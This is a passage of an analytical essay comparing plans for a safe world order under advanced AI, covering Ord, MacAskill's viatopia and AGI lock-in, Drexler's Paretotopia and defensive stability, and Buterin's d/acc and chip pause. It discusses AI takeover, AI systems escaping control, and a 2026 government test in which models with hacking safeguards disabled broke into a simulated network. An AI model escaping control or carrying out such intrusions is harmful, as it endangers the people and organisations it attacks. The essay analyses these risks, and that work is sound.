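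Existential security therefore requires humanity both to remove the risks that exist now and to prevent future ones. Ord put the total risk over the next hundred years at one in six. If humanity faced that risk and then eliminated all later ones, its chance of survival would be 83 percent. If it eliminated this century's risk but then faced a 1 percent risk in each of the next 100 centuries, its chance would be 37 percent.

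Ord compares the first duty to fighting the latest fire, and the second to making changes so that fire never again poses a serious threat. To fulfill the second duty, people need institutions that can spot new dangers early and act on them decisively, but they don't have to foresee every danger. Humanity usually manages risk by trial and error, which doesn't work when it can't recover from the first error.

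| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next 100 years | His view in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| All causes, including others | 1 in 6 | No new figure |

These are rough personal judgments that already allow for serious efforts to reduce the risks. *Critical review of 'The Precipice'* (Fodor 2020) challenges them, especially those for AI and pandemics. Ord's 2024 views come from his talk *The Precipice Revisited*, in which he gave no new numbers because none had changed much.

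On AI, Ord welcomed governments' new interest but worried about the race between the world's largest companies. He also saw some hope in language models because they were not agents by nature and might level off near human ability. Both hopes have since faded, as companies have turned language models into agents that outdo experts at some kinds of research.

### One more prohibition

A stabilizing order must prevent permanent dystopia as well as extinction, because both would be existential catastrophes. A government could comply fully with MIRI's treaty and still alter the genes of every newborn to make its people obedient. Ord wants humanity to be confident in the broad shape of its goal before it takes each bold action that might be irreversible. His examples include genetic changes to human biology.

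MIRI also feared hasty permanent decisions and hoped that a stable period would give people time to avoid them. But a ban on superintelligence protects that period only from AI. People could still make other choices during it that closed off most futures, and Ord's plan would forbid such choices.

Ord would rather make humanity wiser than slow technology in general. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast on *The Precipice* (2020), he argued that if one country held back, others would run ahead, and that the few people who cared about the long-term future would only annoy everyone else by opposing progress. But he also hoped that people would decide deliberately whether to change what humans are, "rather than just going gung-ho". His plan therefore depends on people restraining their use of some technologies after inventing them.

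The reason for delaying irreversible choices is that people have often been certain of moral views that were terribly wrong. In a 2018 interview excerpted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), William MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious and still defended slavery. He thinks people today are probably making mistakes just as bad. He imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years working out what is valuable, with "as little locked in as possible". If humanity lasted a billion years, that would be like spending seven hours of an 80-year life deciding what to do with the rest of it.

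MacAskill also thought it would be reckless to tell even an obedient AI to find out what was right and then do it. He wanted AI systems to offer arguments and people to judge those arguments, though people might gradually hand more of the decisions to AI.

### Could early choices really last?

Waiting is worth the trouble only if early choices have lasting effects. Most past rulers' choices faded because the rulers died, their successors disagreed, or foreigners invaded. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could change this. By their definition, a feature of society becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in society might still change a great deal, but within a narrower range.

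MacAskill retells their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), using the example of a dominant power that wants to keep a constitution in force forever. The power trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and builds police and military robots that obey it. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. The working AGIs may change as they learn, so the power periodically loads the original to check that they still have the same goals. This would be like Americans being able to ask Madison and Hamilton what they had meant.

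MacAskill adds other ways for choices to last. Rulers might stop dying. He imagines a Stalin who had uploaded his mind and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime could also design its citizens to approve of it, and would then not need to spy on them. In space, the first claims might be permanent if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer. MacAskill thinks a few minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy.

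A regime need not have all these tools at the start. If its leaders were secure for ten years, they could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each term is twice as long as the last and the regime has a 10 percent chance of falling in the first. If that chance stayed the same each term, the regime would have a 35 percent chance of surviving ten terms, or about 10,000 years. If the chance halved each term, the regime would have about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever, so a dictatorship could benefit from the same arithmetic as existential security.

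In MacAskill's judgment, events this century will settle about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future will be, mostly through things other than extinction or AI takeover. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that AI could lead to societies stable for billions of years, conceded in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* that his case was "pretty hand-wavy".

The later work is more detailed, but its main scheme requires someone to align an AGI with a complicated constitution. If Yudkowsky is right about how hard alignment is, anyone who tried this soon would get an uncontrolled AI. The claim about space depends on whether defense is easier than attack between stars, which nobody can test yet. The evidence shows that some choices could plausibly be permanent, which is enough to justify caution about a few of them, but it doesn't show that most large choices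 would be permanent.

MacAskill also argues against treating AI takeover as the only lasting danger. An AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build its own civilization. Calling that outcome bad in the long run requires judging some lasting civilizations to be better than others, and one human regime could be judged better than another in the same way. This argument does not weaken the more immediate reason to prevent AI takeover, which is that it might kill everyone alive.

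### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of viatopia, which he defines in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". People can aim for such a state without knowing what the best future is, much as a teenager with no career in mind can still benefit from a good education.

A footnote defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. Suppose that outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. A society with a 60 percent chance of a future worth 90 and a 40 percent chance of extinction has an expected value of 54, so it qualifies. If it instead had a 40 percent chance of a dystopia worth −100, its expected value would be 14 and it would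 not qualify.

This threshold is quite different from existential security. A society facing a 40 percent risk of extinction could still be a viatopia, though it would be far from secure in Ord's sense. A perfectly safe society would not be a viatopia if it was certain to achieve a future worth only 40. MacAskill's provisional list of conditions is stricter about safety than the formula.

The list begins with things that would help a society whatever it was aiming for:

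- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

MacAskill adds conditions that would help the society steer toward a good future. Many futures should remain possible, and people should be able and motivated to reflect on their values. Better arguments should win out over time, and decisions should help people achieve what they value. These arrangements should also be hard to overturn. People would have to build most of this, but an order that met the conditions would also have to prevent wars, catastrophes and choices that closed off too many options.

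Viatopia also need not last for thousands of years. MacAskill points out that superintelligence could do so much thinking that the period of reflection might be short. Minds running 10,000 times faster than ours could do 10,000 years of philosophy in one year, though human voters would still need to consider the conclusions at their usual speed.

The essay does not name an enforcer, but in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill favored slowing or even pausing AI development once AI does AI research. A panel of experts, perhaps including some skeptics, might declare that this had happened, and countries would then hold a convention to decide what to do next. METR's finding that AI already speeds up Anthropic's progress suggests that such a convention may be due soon. MacAskill opposed an immediate halt to new training runs because it would let more companies catch up with the few leading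 ones, which he considers surprisingly sensible.

### Many communities under a small state

MacAskill mentions two older frameworks that could be versions of viatopia. One is the "meta-utopia" in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a society of many communities, each with its own idea of the good life. People may leave any community, and nobody may impose their vision on others. The state protects people from force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little else. Essential Scholars (2023) explains that the state keeps membership voluntary by protecting people's rights, so they can leave a community that turns out badly.

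Scott Alexander proposed something similar in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. Communities with very different cultures would live side by side under a central government. The personal blog Survey & Range notes that models of this kind depend on a right to exit. For that right to mean anything, somebody has to stop communities from conquering their neighbors or imprisoning their members, and make sure children learn there are other places to live. The central government would also have to deal with harm that crosses borders, such as pollution.

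In a world with AGI, the central state's duties would grow. A community that built an uncontrolled superintelligence or an engineered plague could kill people everywhere, so freedom to experiment could not extend to either. A right to leave would not protect citizens whom their community had designed never to want to leave. It also would not help digital minds whose owners kept them on private computers, where extreme suffering might go unseen. The central state would have to inspect laboratories and data centers, so it would do much more than Nozick's small government.

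MacAskill hopes that people's free choices would allow the best societies to win out over time. But in the interview he describes a problem for any order that relies on voluntary membership. People may care a little about a common moral good, such as relieving poverty, and be willing to pay for it if everyone else does, but each person still gains by dropping out at the last minute. If people could edit their own minds, some might even remove their concern for the common good to avoid paying. MacAskill thinks this is a reason to have an authority that can make binding rules.

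### Could the delay become permanent?

Enforcing a delay is itself a momentous choice, because the enforcer has to overrule everyone who wants to go ahead. Robin Hanson makes this objection in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, a 2021 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He points out that irreversible change is common, and that many small choices can add up within a few decades to something extremely hard to undo. No one decided that whole cities should depend on cars, for example. Hanson thinks that preventing all such change for centuries would take much more control than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic, and would amount to a world government.

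People would also get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the delay required a strong consensus, a small group could veto it, and the regime might continue forever. Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, asks why people who could spend 10,000 years on a shared philosophy project would ever want to stop.

Ord's *The Precipice* warns that a world government with a single point of control could bring global totalitarianism or permanently lock in bad values. Ord guesses that the world would do better with the "bare minimum" of binding international rules needed to keep one or two countries from jeopardizing everyone's future. Such rules might be enough for bioweapons and AI, but delaying changes to human biology could require inspectors in every fertility clinic.

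In an online discussion, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one commenter replied to Hanson that he would permit changes that are extremely hard to reverse and forbid only those that are irreversible even in principle. Hanson answered that, given a large enough cost and enough coordination, it isn't clear that anything except total extinction is irreversible.

This seems too strong. Nobody could recall a spacecraft that had left for another galaxy at nearly the speed of light, and people living under an AGI-enforced constitution might be unable to repeal it. A ban on a short list of such acts would not restrict ordinary social change. A ban on anything that many people badly wanted would be harder to defend. As another commenter observed, governments could hardly fund Alzheimer's research while forbidding treatments that let people live past 120 until philosophers had settled the matter.

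Other commenters argued that the alternatives are worse, including destruction by AGI and economic pressure that erodes human values. Hanson disagreed, saying he would rather have an unconstrained "Age of Em", the economy of software copies of human brains described in his book, than an eternal long reflection. He said it would probably contain more of what he values than today's world does. One defender of the long reflection pointed out that humans have lived through tens of thousands of years with little technological change. This suggests that a static society is possible, but it also makes it more plausible that such a society might never end, as Hanson fears.

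MacAskill's newer idea, viatopia, avoids some of the objection because it can be brief. He has compared it to the convention that wrote the US Constitution, which fixed a process for making decisions and left room to experiment. But a process that nobody can easily overturn is still a kind of lock-in, and the rules for ending it matter a great deal. Suppose 20 blocs of countries vote on lifting a delay, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of voting yes. If the vote must be unanimous, the chance of lifting the delay is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If 14 votes are enough, it is over 99 percent. The delay could instead expire unless the blocs renewed it, but if renewal had to be unanimous, any one bloc could end the delay, including the one most eager to claim other star systems.

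## Making cooperation pay: Drexler's Paretotopia

A bloc that wanted other star systems for itself might agree to share them if fighting put something more valuable at risk. The engineer Eric Drexler, who did early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI could put most of the world's powers in that position. He made the argument in a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference in London.

Economists call an outcome Pareto-preferred if it leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Drexler's "Paretotopia" is a future in which almost everyone gains so much that few have reason to fight over shares. It need not be equal, and in the talk he imagined billionaires who stay on top and build starships while the world's poor have only orbital spacecraft. He said he was serious.

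### Shares and abundance

Two powers that divide a fixed stock of resources have opposite interests, because one can gain only what the other loses. Ordinary growth changes this slowly. At 3.5 percent a year, roughly the world economy's usual rate, resources take about 200 years to grow a thousandfold, and no government plans that far ahead. Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, considers what happens if AI makes thousandfold growth possible within a government's planning horizon. He measures value by the logarithm of resources, so every doubling is worth the same amount.

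Drexler argues mostly from diagrams, but an invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose two powers hold 1 unit each, and AI can raise the total from 2 units to 2,000. An even split gives each power 1,000 units, worth ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. A power that seized 90 percent would have 1,800 units, worth ln 1,800 ≈ 7.5. If it tried and failed, it would have only its original unit, worth ln 1 = 0. Fighting therefore has an expected value of 7.5(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of failure, and is better than an even split only if *p* is below about 8 percent.

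| Total after growth | Value of half | Value of 90 percent | Fighting pays only if the chance of failure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 59% |
| 20 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 20% |
| 200 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 11% |
| 2,000 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 8% |

Taking 90 percent instead of half adds ln 1.8 ≈ 0.6 to a power's utility, however large the total is. In this model, abundance deters greed because a power that tries to take more and fails loses more, while the reward for success stays the same. Drexler suspects that real people's desire for more wealth weakens faster than the logarithm implies. Most would be much keener to double an income of $100,000 than to double a windfall of $100 million.

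The example leaves out many factors, some of which favor peace. A war might leave the loser with only a tenth of what it had at the start, which would lower the limit to 6 percent. But a defeated power might also share in the abundance. If it got 10 percent of the 2,000 units, the limit would rise to 27 percent, so a government that expected a generous victor would have more reason to risk war. The example also assumes that leaders can estimate their chances, but overconfident leaders have started many wars.

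Drexler adds that his argument applies only to a single decision about the whole expansion. If two powers quarrel over each year's output separately, no one quarrel puts a thousandfold gain at stake, so leaders have to recognize the whole prospect in advance. In 2018 he thought officials were not ready to discuss it, so he wanted unofficial talks between rival countries to produce draft agreements. Once AI was visibly about to multiply production, a fight over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd, and governments could take up the drafts.

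The gains might also be smaller or slower than Drexler hopes. He expects factories that build things atom by atom to supply much of the abundance, though he concedes in *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* that many steps remain. His case doesn't depend on thousandfold growth, because the limit in the example already falls to 20 percent after tenfold growth.

### Defensive stability

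Even a state that wanted only a fair share would worry that a rival might use its own share to build weapons. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler accepts that abundance gives states a motive to cooperate but doesn't make them secure. They still face the security dilemma, in which one state builds weapons to protect itself and another, alarmed, arms in response.

His solution is defensive stability, a military situation in which each side can protect itself without being able to threaten the others. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, and mildest when defenders have the advantage and the weapons are easy to tell apart. Drexler argues in *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) that advanced AI could move the world from the worst case to the mildest.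 AI systems would design defenses, automated factories would build them in enormous numbers, and inspectors would confirm that nobody was preparing an attack.

The defenses could work even if they cost more than the weapons they stop. Drexler (2024), in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, points out that discussions of whether a technology favors defense usually assume that both sides build on a similar scale. Suppose an interceptor costs three times as much as an attack drone. If both sides spend the same amount, the attacker wins. If a treaty limits each side to 1,000 drones but allows 10,000 interceptors, an attack will probably fail. This argument is a reasonable answer to commentators such as CWPS (2025), a small institute that expects cheap drones and AI to let offense dominate. But it depends on the treaty, since a state that secretly built 30,000 drones would regain the advantage.

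In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler illustrates the choice between two great powers with stylized payoffs. If both seek defensive stability, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek domination, each faces a gamble between 100 and −100. He thinks well-informed states with confidence in each other would cooperate, and that they don't now largely because they assume defensive stability is technically impossible.

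Another obstacle is that, with Drexler's numbers, each power does better by seeking domination whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the rival cooperates, a power gets 100 by seeking domination and 95 by cooperating. If the rival seeks domination, doing the same is an even gamble worth 0 on average, while cooperating is worth −100. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and learning that defensive stability is possible would not end it.

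Inspections could remove the advantage of a surprise attack if they exposed preparations early enough for the other side to respond. A power would then be choosing between a guaranteed payoff of 95 and an open contest, and it would need a 97.5 percent chance of winning to find the two equally attractive. Drexler's plan therefore depends on verification at least as much as on abundance.

### Inspections that protect secrets

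A military inspector who learns enough to confirm that a country has no forbidden missiles may also learn how to destroy its permitted ones. Drexler's answer to this problem is "structured transparency", which means controlling exactly what each party can learn, when, and for what purpose.

Rivals have agreed to limited monitoring before. In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler (2024) recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's surveillance aircraft fly over their military facilities, with restrictions on the cameras and the number of flights. They also agreed to on-site inspections of missile factories, with limits on how often inspectors could come and what they could see.

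Drexler would apply the same approach to domestic surveillance. AI systems in a sealed computing environment could search detailed data for signs of a planned bombing or a bioweapon, but could report only specific evidence of a threat. Human investigators could ask a limited number of questions about particular cases, so an agency allowed 1,000 queries a year could not use them to watch 50 million people. Strong evidence would give investigators access to more data, much as a subpoena does, and several parties would have to agree to sensitive steps.

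Nielsen hoped for surveillance that provably protects liberty but had no design for it. Drexler supplies some of the parts for one, and banks and census offices already use simpler versions of them. He acknowledges that large systems would be complex, could fail, and would have to earn trust. Such systems would probably work better between states than within one, because a great power that caught its rival cheating could leave the agreement and rearm, while citizens whose government removed the limits on its own surveillance might have no way to restore them.

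### Dangers that still need enforcement

Incentives could reduce the danger of war between major powers, of arms races and of a scramble for resources in space. Drexler also proposes incentives, rather than a ban, to curb the race between rival AI projects. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler (2025) argues that no state can be confident of winning, because new algorithms keep proving predictions wrong and governments don't know what their rivals know. For example, American officials learned in 2023 that Chinese hackers had been inside critical US infrastructure for years.

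Wealth would not deter someone who wants to kill as many people as possible. Drexler therefore suggests that even if nothing could stop an engineered pandemic once it began, AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the organism. He admits that this capability immediately suggests a dystopia. The order would also have to detect AI systems that had escaped control and find offensive weapons that states had hidden. So it needs prohibitions and worldwide monitoring, though the great powers would keep their autonomy and no single authority would rule them.

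A seizure of power inside a country is harder to fit into this scheme. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, another 2018 talk, Drexler said he worried less about whether companies could align their AI than about whether the companies' own aims were good. In his Paretotopia talk, he said that one could describe stable situations with less oppression, but he didn't describe any. Defensive stability might even help a dictator, because no one could invade the country, however it treated its people.

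### Rulers who want power, and desires without limit

Some governments want to be stronger than their rivals, and growth does little to satisfy that desire. Suppose a power in the worked example also values its advantage over the other, measured as the log of the ratio of their resources. An even split adds nothing to its score, while a 90 percent share adds ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If it weights this advantage equally with its own wealth, the 8 percent limit rises to 29 percent.

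Drexler replies that people can satisfy some of their desires completely, and that anyone can use information without taking it from others. Rich people could also stay richer than everyone else in a world where everyone lived well. But he concedes that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". A footnote to *Coercive Cooperation* adds, with some irony, that his payoffs may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". His remaining answer is that a good military defense might stop a ruler who could not be talked out of conquest.

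Someone might instead want ever more of something that resources can always produce, such as temples or happy people. Value would then rise in direct proportion to resources, and fighting in the 2,000-unit example would be worth the risk if the chance of failure were below about 44 percent. More growth would barely lower this threshold, because it never falls below 1 − 50/90, which is also about 44 percent. People with some value systems might refuse to bargain at all.

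### The years before the defenses exist

The defenses meant to keep the peace would also come late. Drexler expects AI to produce secure software first, because it is improving quickly at writing code and proving theorems. Trustworthy inspections depend on that software and would come next, followed by vastly expanded manufacturing. Large-scale verified defenses would come last because they depend on all three. States could therefore have factories able to mass-produce weapons before they have defenses against those weapons.

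A state that thought it was losing the race might attack during that time, even if it was mistaken. Drexler describes a nuclear explosion high above the sea near an enemy's coast. It would destroy unprotected electronics, including data centers, for hundreds of kilometers without directly hurting anyone, and the attacker might gamble that the reply would be similarly limited. The Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* makes the related point that the expectation of an AI takeover could start a war even if AGI turned out to be impossible.

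Drexler replies that governments can prepare for a late change of course without disarming now. They would continue to compete while analysts worked out detailed plans for defense and inspection. When the danger became obvious, the same arms companies and factories could switch to making defenses. He thinks the change would probably take years, though AI might shorten it to months.

A state that saw the opportunity first could also put pressure on a reluctant rival, which Drexler calls coercive cooperation. He would rather it warn the rival of what is likely to happen anyway than threaten a punishment that may also harm the state carrying it out, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. For example, one government might tell another that their arms race could destroy them both. Drexler thinks that if the rival understood that mutual security was possible and still refused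 it, the refusal would suggest hostile intent and further arming would be a natural response.

A government might also refuse because it distrusted the inspections, and treating this as hostility would make the race worse. Drexler wants uncertainty to discourage a bid for dominance, but the same uncertainty would make it hard to tell when to change course. MAIM at least gives states a way to delay a dangerous project in the meantime, while Drexler's plan relies more on leaders' caution.

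### Many services or one agent

The argument assumes that people can direct very capable AI. In his 2018 talk on superintelligence, Drexler described a growing collection of services, including one that develops new services, rather than a single machine with its own plans. His example was a translation system that knew everything about history, chemistry and human motives. It would translate text from one language to another without pursuing any goal in the world.

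Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, argues that arguments like Omohundro's that AI will seek resources and power apply only to systems that act on long-term goals of their own. Animals evolved to survive, but developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks. He would divide large projects among many systems. Some would propose competing plans for people to choose from, others would carry out tasks with fixed budgets, and others would check the results.

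Drexler grants that AI can learn to imitate human ambition from its training data, and that some kinds of training or commercial pressure could produce systems that protect themselves. He says his approach reduces risk but does not eliminate it. Selecting AI to please people could also do great harm, even if the AI never rebels, by weakening people's judgment and their control over their own lives.

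In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Owen Cotton-Barratt is sympathetic to Drexler but notes that Drexler says little about when people would want agents anyway. This is a serious gap, because companies already sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Drexler sees these products as support for his view, since they organize work on particular tasks. But a customer who wants to save time has a reason to give an agent broader tasks and check it less often, and a government in an arms race has an even stronger reason to do so.

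The possibility of losing control strengthens one part of Drexler's case. If racing added a 10 percent chance of losing control of AI, and that outcome was no better for a power than its starting position, then in the 2,000-unit example even a power certain to beat its rival would do better to cooperate. But losing control would also undermine the defenses, because AI would design them and help to check them. Drexler proposes having competing AI systems look for one another's mistakes and using software that comes with mathematical proofs. Rival governments would have to trust those checks before they gave up their offensive weapons.

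## Strengthening defense in place of bans: Buterin's d/acc

Drexler wants provably secure software so that rival states can trust each other's inspections. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would give similar tools to towns, companies and households. In 2023 he proposed d/acc, a program to speed up technologies that favor defense and decentralization. The name plays on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement to speed up technology in general.

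*d/acc: one year later* (Buterin 2025) explains what goes wrong if people drop any part of the program. If they speed up technology but neglect defense, they face a constant risk that somebody will attack, or will pose as everyone's protector and never give up the position. If they build defenses but centralize them, they may end up with something like Bostrom's freedom tag. If they try to stop progress, whoever cheats most gets ahead.

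### Four kinds of defense

Biological defense is meant to stop pandemics, including engineered ones, and one of its main tools is cleaner indoor air. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin 2025) estimates how much such defenses could slow an airborne disease. Filters, ventilation and germ-killing lamps might cut its spread fourfold, sensors that immediately told people they were infected threefold, and stronger immune defenses 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction (4 × 3 × 1.5). A measles patient infects roughly 15 people in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to about 0.8, so outbreaks would die out.

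Buterin's full range is a 10- to 20-fold reduction in transmission, which he thinks would stop even measles. At the low end, though, each patient would still infect 1.5 others and the disease would keep spreading. Coverage matters more than how well the devices work. If half of all infections happened in places with none of these measures, each patient would still infect about eight people.

Cyber defense should keep hackers, human or AI, out of the computers that run hospitals and power plants. Buterin puts much of his hope in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

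Buterin considers sturdy infrastructure a more neglected form of physical defense than missile shields. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than blast and radiation. Satellite internet has helped keep Ukraine connected during the war, and a town with its own solar panels and batteries could keep its water pumps running after an attack on the national grid.

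Information defense is meant to protect people from mass deception. Buterin's favorite example is Community Notes, a system on the social network X that adds corrections to misleading posts. It favors notes that users across the political spectrum approve, so one party's supporters can't easily get a note published on their own. He also wants people to have an AI on their own devices that warns them when a more powerful AI is trying to manipulate them.

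All this would need funding, and few companies can make money from a vaccine recipe that anyone may copy. Buterin has helped to develop "quadratic funding", in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets (100 × √1)² = $10,000, mostly from a matching fund, whereas a single $100 donation gets it only $100. The formula rewards broad support, but he reports that it quickly became a popularity contest and gave nothing to useful projects that few people had heard of. Such a system might favor air filters for schools over software deep inside a power grid.

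### Why not a central protector?

Buterin considers a central enforcer one of the main dangers. He argues that central authorities were often the source of the risk during the Covid pandemic. Governments had funded virus research that may have caused the outbreak, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne.

AI could make a bad central authority much worse. Old empires could not watch everybody, because officials were far away and had limited attention. Buterin fears that AI will remove both limits and let a board of five people control a whole country. A powerful AI might also take over a central surveillance system and use it against the people it was built to protect.

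He therefore prefers to protect potential victims, or "armor the sheep", than to track down every potential attacker, as a surveillance state would under the vulnerable world hypothesis. He also thinks free societies do best where defense is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, and that where attack is easy, people fight until the strongest party rules. If he is right, better defenses would reduce the need for an enforcer as well as the damage from attacks.

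In 2023 Buterin asked people on social media whether they would rather see advanced AI monopolized by one group or delayed by ten years for everyone. He ran nine polls, varying the monopolist, and a majority chose the delay every time. The polls were small and probably reached mostly people who already followed him. They are also weak support for d/acc, because it was not one of the options and the delay that won was closer to a ban.

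Buterin doesn't trust a balance among many independent AI systems to last on its own either. One program once ran more than 70 percent of the computers that maintain Ethereum, and its share fell below 45 percent only after people worked to reduce it. In the long run, he would connect human brains to computers, and perhaps eventually upload human minds, so that people become part of the superintelligence. He recognizes that people worry because such steps are irreversible, and he wants open-source developers to lead the work. Ord would delay such steps.

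### A pause button for the world's AI chips

Critics concerned with AI safety told Buterin that his 2023 proposal would take too long. They argued that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, people can't finish the defenses first, so they also have to slow the danger down. He found this the most compelling argument against the proposal, and in 2025 he offered two answers.

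The first is legal liability. Users would pay for harm they caused with AI, and so might the companies that build the systems or offer them as a service. Buterin also suggests holding people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. That would give a water company with badly protected computers a strong reason to secure them. But he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he admits that liability doesn't restrain them. Courts also couldn't enforce liability after human extinction, so the rule has to work by making people careful after smaller accidents.

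If that were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Manufacturers would build a lock into every new industrial AI chip, but not into home computers. Each chip would stop unless it received three digital signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The signatures would unlock all the chips or none, so no government could exempt its own army.

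This does bring back a ban, at least for a while. During a pause, the ban would be broader in one respect than MIRI's treaty, which lets people keep running existing models. Most AI services, including harmless ones, would have to close or shrink drastically.

A ban on making industrial AI chips without the lock would be a second prohibition, and it would have to hold at all times. A state that secretly made unlocked chips would have the only large working data centers during a pause. Buterin suggests random inspections, and he thinks a treaty on the most advanced hardware is probably the least intrusive way to slow risky AI. His fallback therefore needs inspectors and an agreement between governments, but not surveillance of ordinary citizens. It would also take years to become effective, because the chips already in use have no lock.

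The three bodies would hold considerable central power, since any one of them could shut down the data centers by refusing to sign. If each had a 2 percent chance per year of doing this without good reason, the chance of at least one needless shutdown would be 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 percent per year. The lock itself also has no mechanism to end a pause after two years. Even so, the bodies would have far less power than Bostrom's authority, because they could stop machines but not arrest people.

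Buterin still preferred this plan in March 2026, when Senator Sanders was calling for a halt to AI data centers. Basu (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* that Buterin thought the ability to cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent would be better than a complete halt.

A pause would help for only a limited time, and the defenses would have to be ready before it ran out. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as in the estimate MIRI cites, better algorithms would cancel a tenfold cut in available computing in about two years and a hundredfold cut in about four. Buterin calls both liability and the pause stopgaps, because a laptop may be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer now.

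### Attack and defense in 2026

Buterin expects computer security to favor the defender in the end. A superhuman tool for finding bugs would let an attacker do a lot of damage if no one else had it. Once everyone had such tools, programmers would find the bugs before releasing their software. He supports this with a chart of falling bug rates, but the figures come from a survey compiled by an AI, so they are weak evidence, and the events of 2026 are a better test.

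The best news for Buterin's view came in October, when Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years, and Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, notes that formal verification had been too expensive for almost everyone.

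These proofs cover every possible input of up to 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them.

The guarantees are narrow, however. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 test programs built from the libraries, running in a mathematical model of one type of chip and the Linux operating system. The proofs show that these programs will finish without a crash or a memory error. They don't cover every way other software might use the same libraries.

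A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing, as when a bank's website shows customers one another's statements. Such mistakes rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests four ways of finding them with AI, of which the simplest worked best. Buterin expected such bugs to survive, because it is hard to state exactly what people want a program to do. He thinks the systems people's lives depend on can still be made secure, since "keep attackers out" is a fairly clear requirement. That seems more plausible for a pump controller than for a hospital network that thousands of people have to use.

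Attackers made progress too. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether the two OpenAI models could break into a simulated company network without human help. Security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. Both models broke in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

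The test conditions favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra might refuse the task, and a real company might notice the intrusion. The test also had no AI on the defending side, so it doesn't measure the contest Buterin has in mind.

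Evidence from real attacks is less precise but points in the same direction. In early November, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but he also saw defenders improving (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). AI was helping them find and fix flaws faster than ever, and the developers of Linux's core had repaired more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws.

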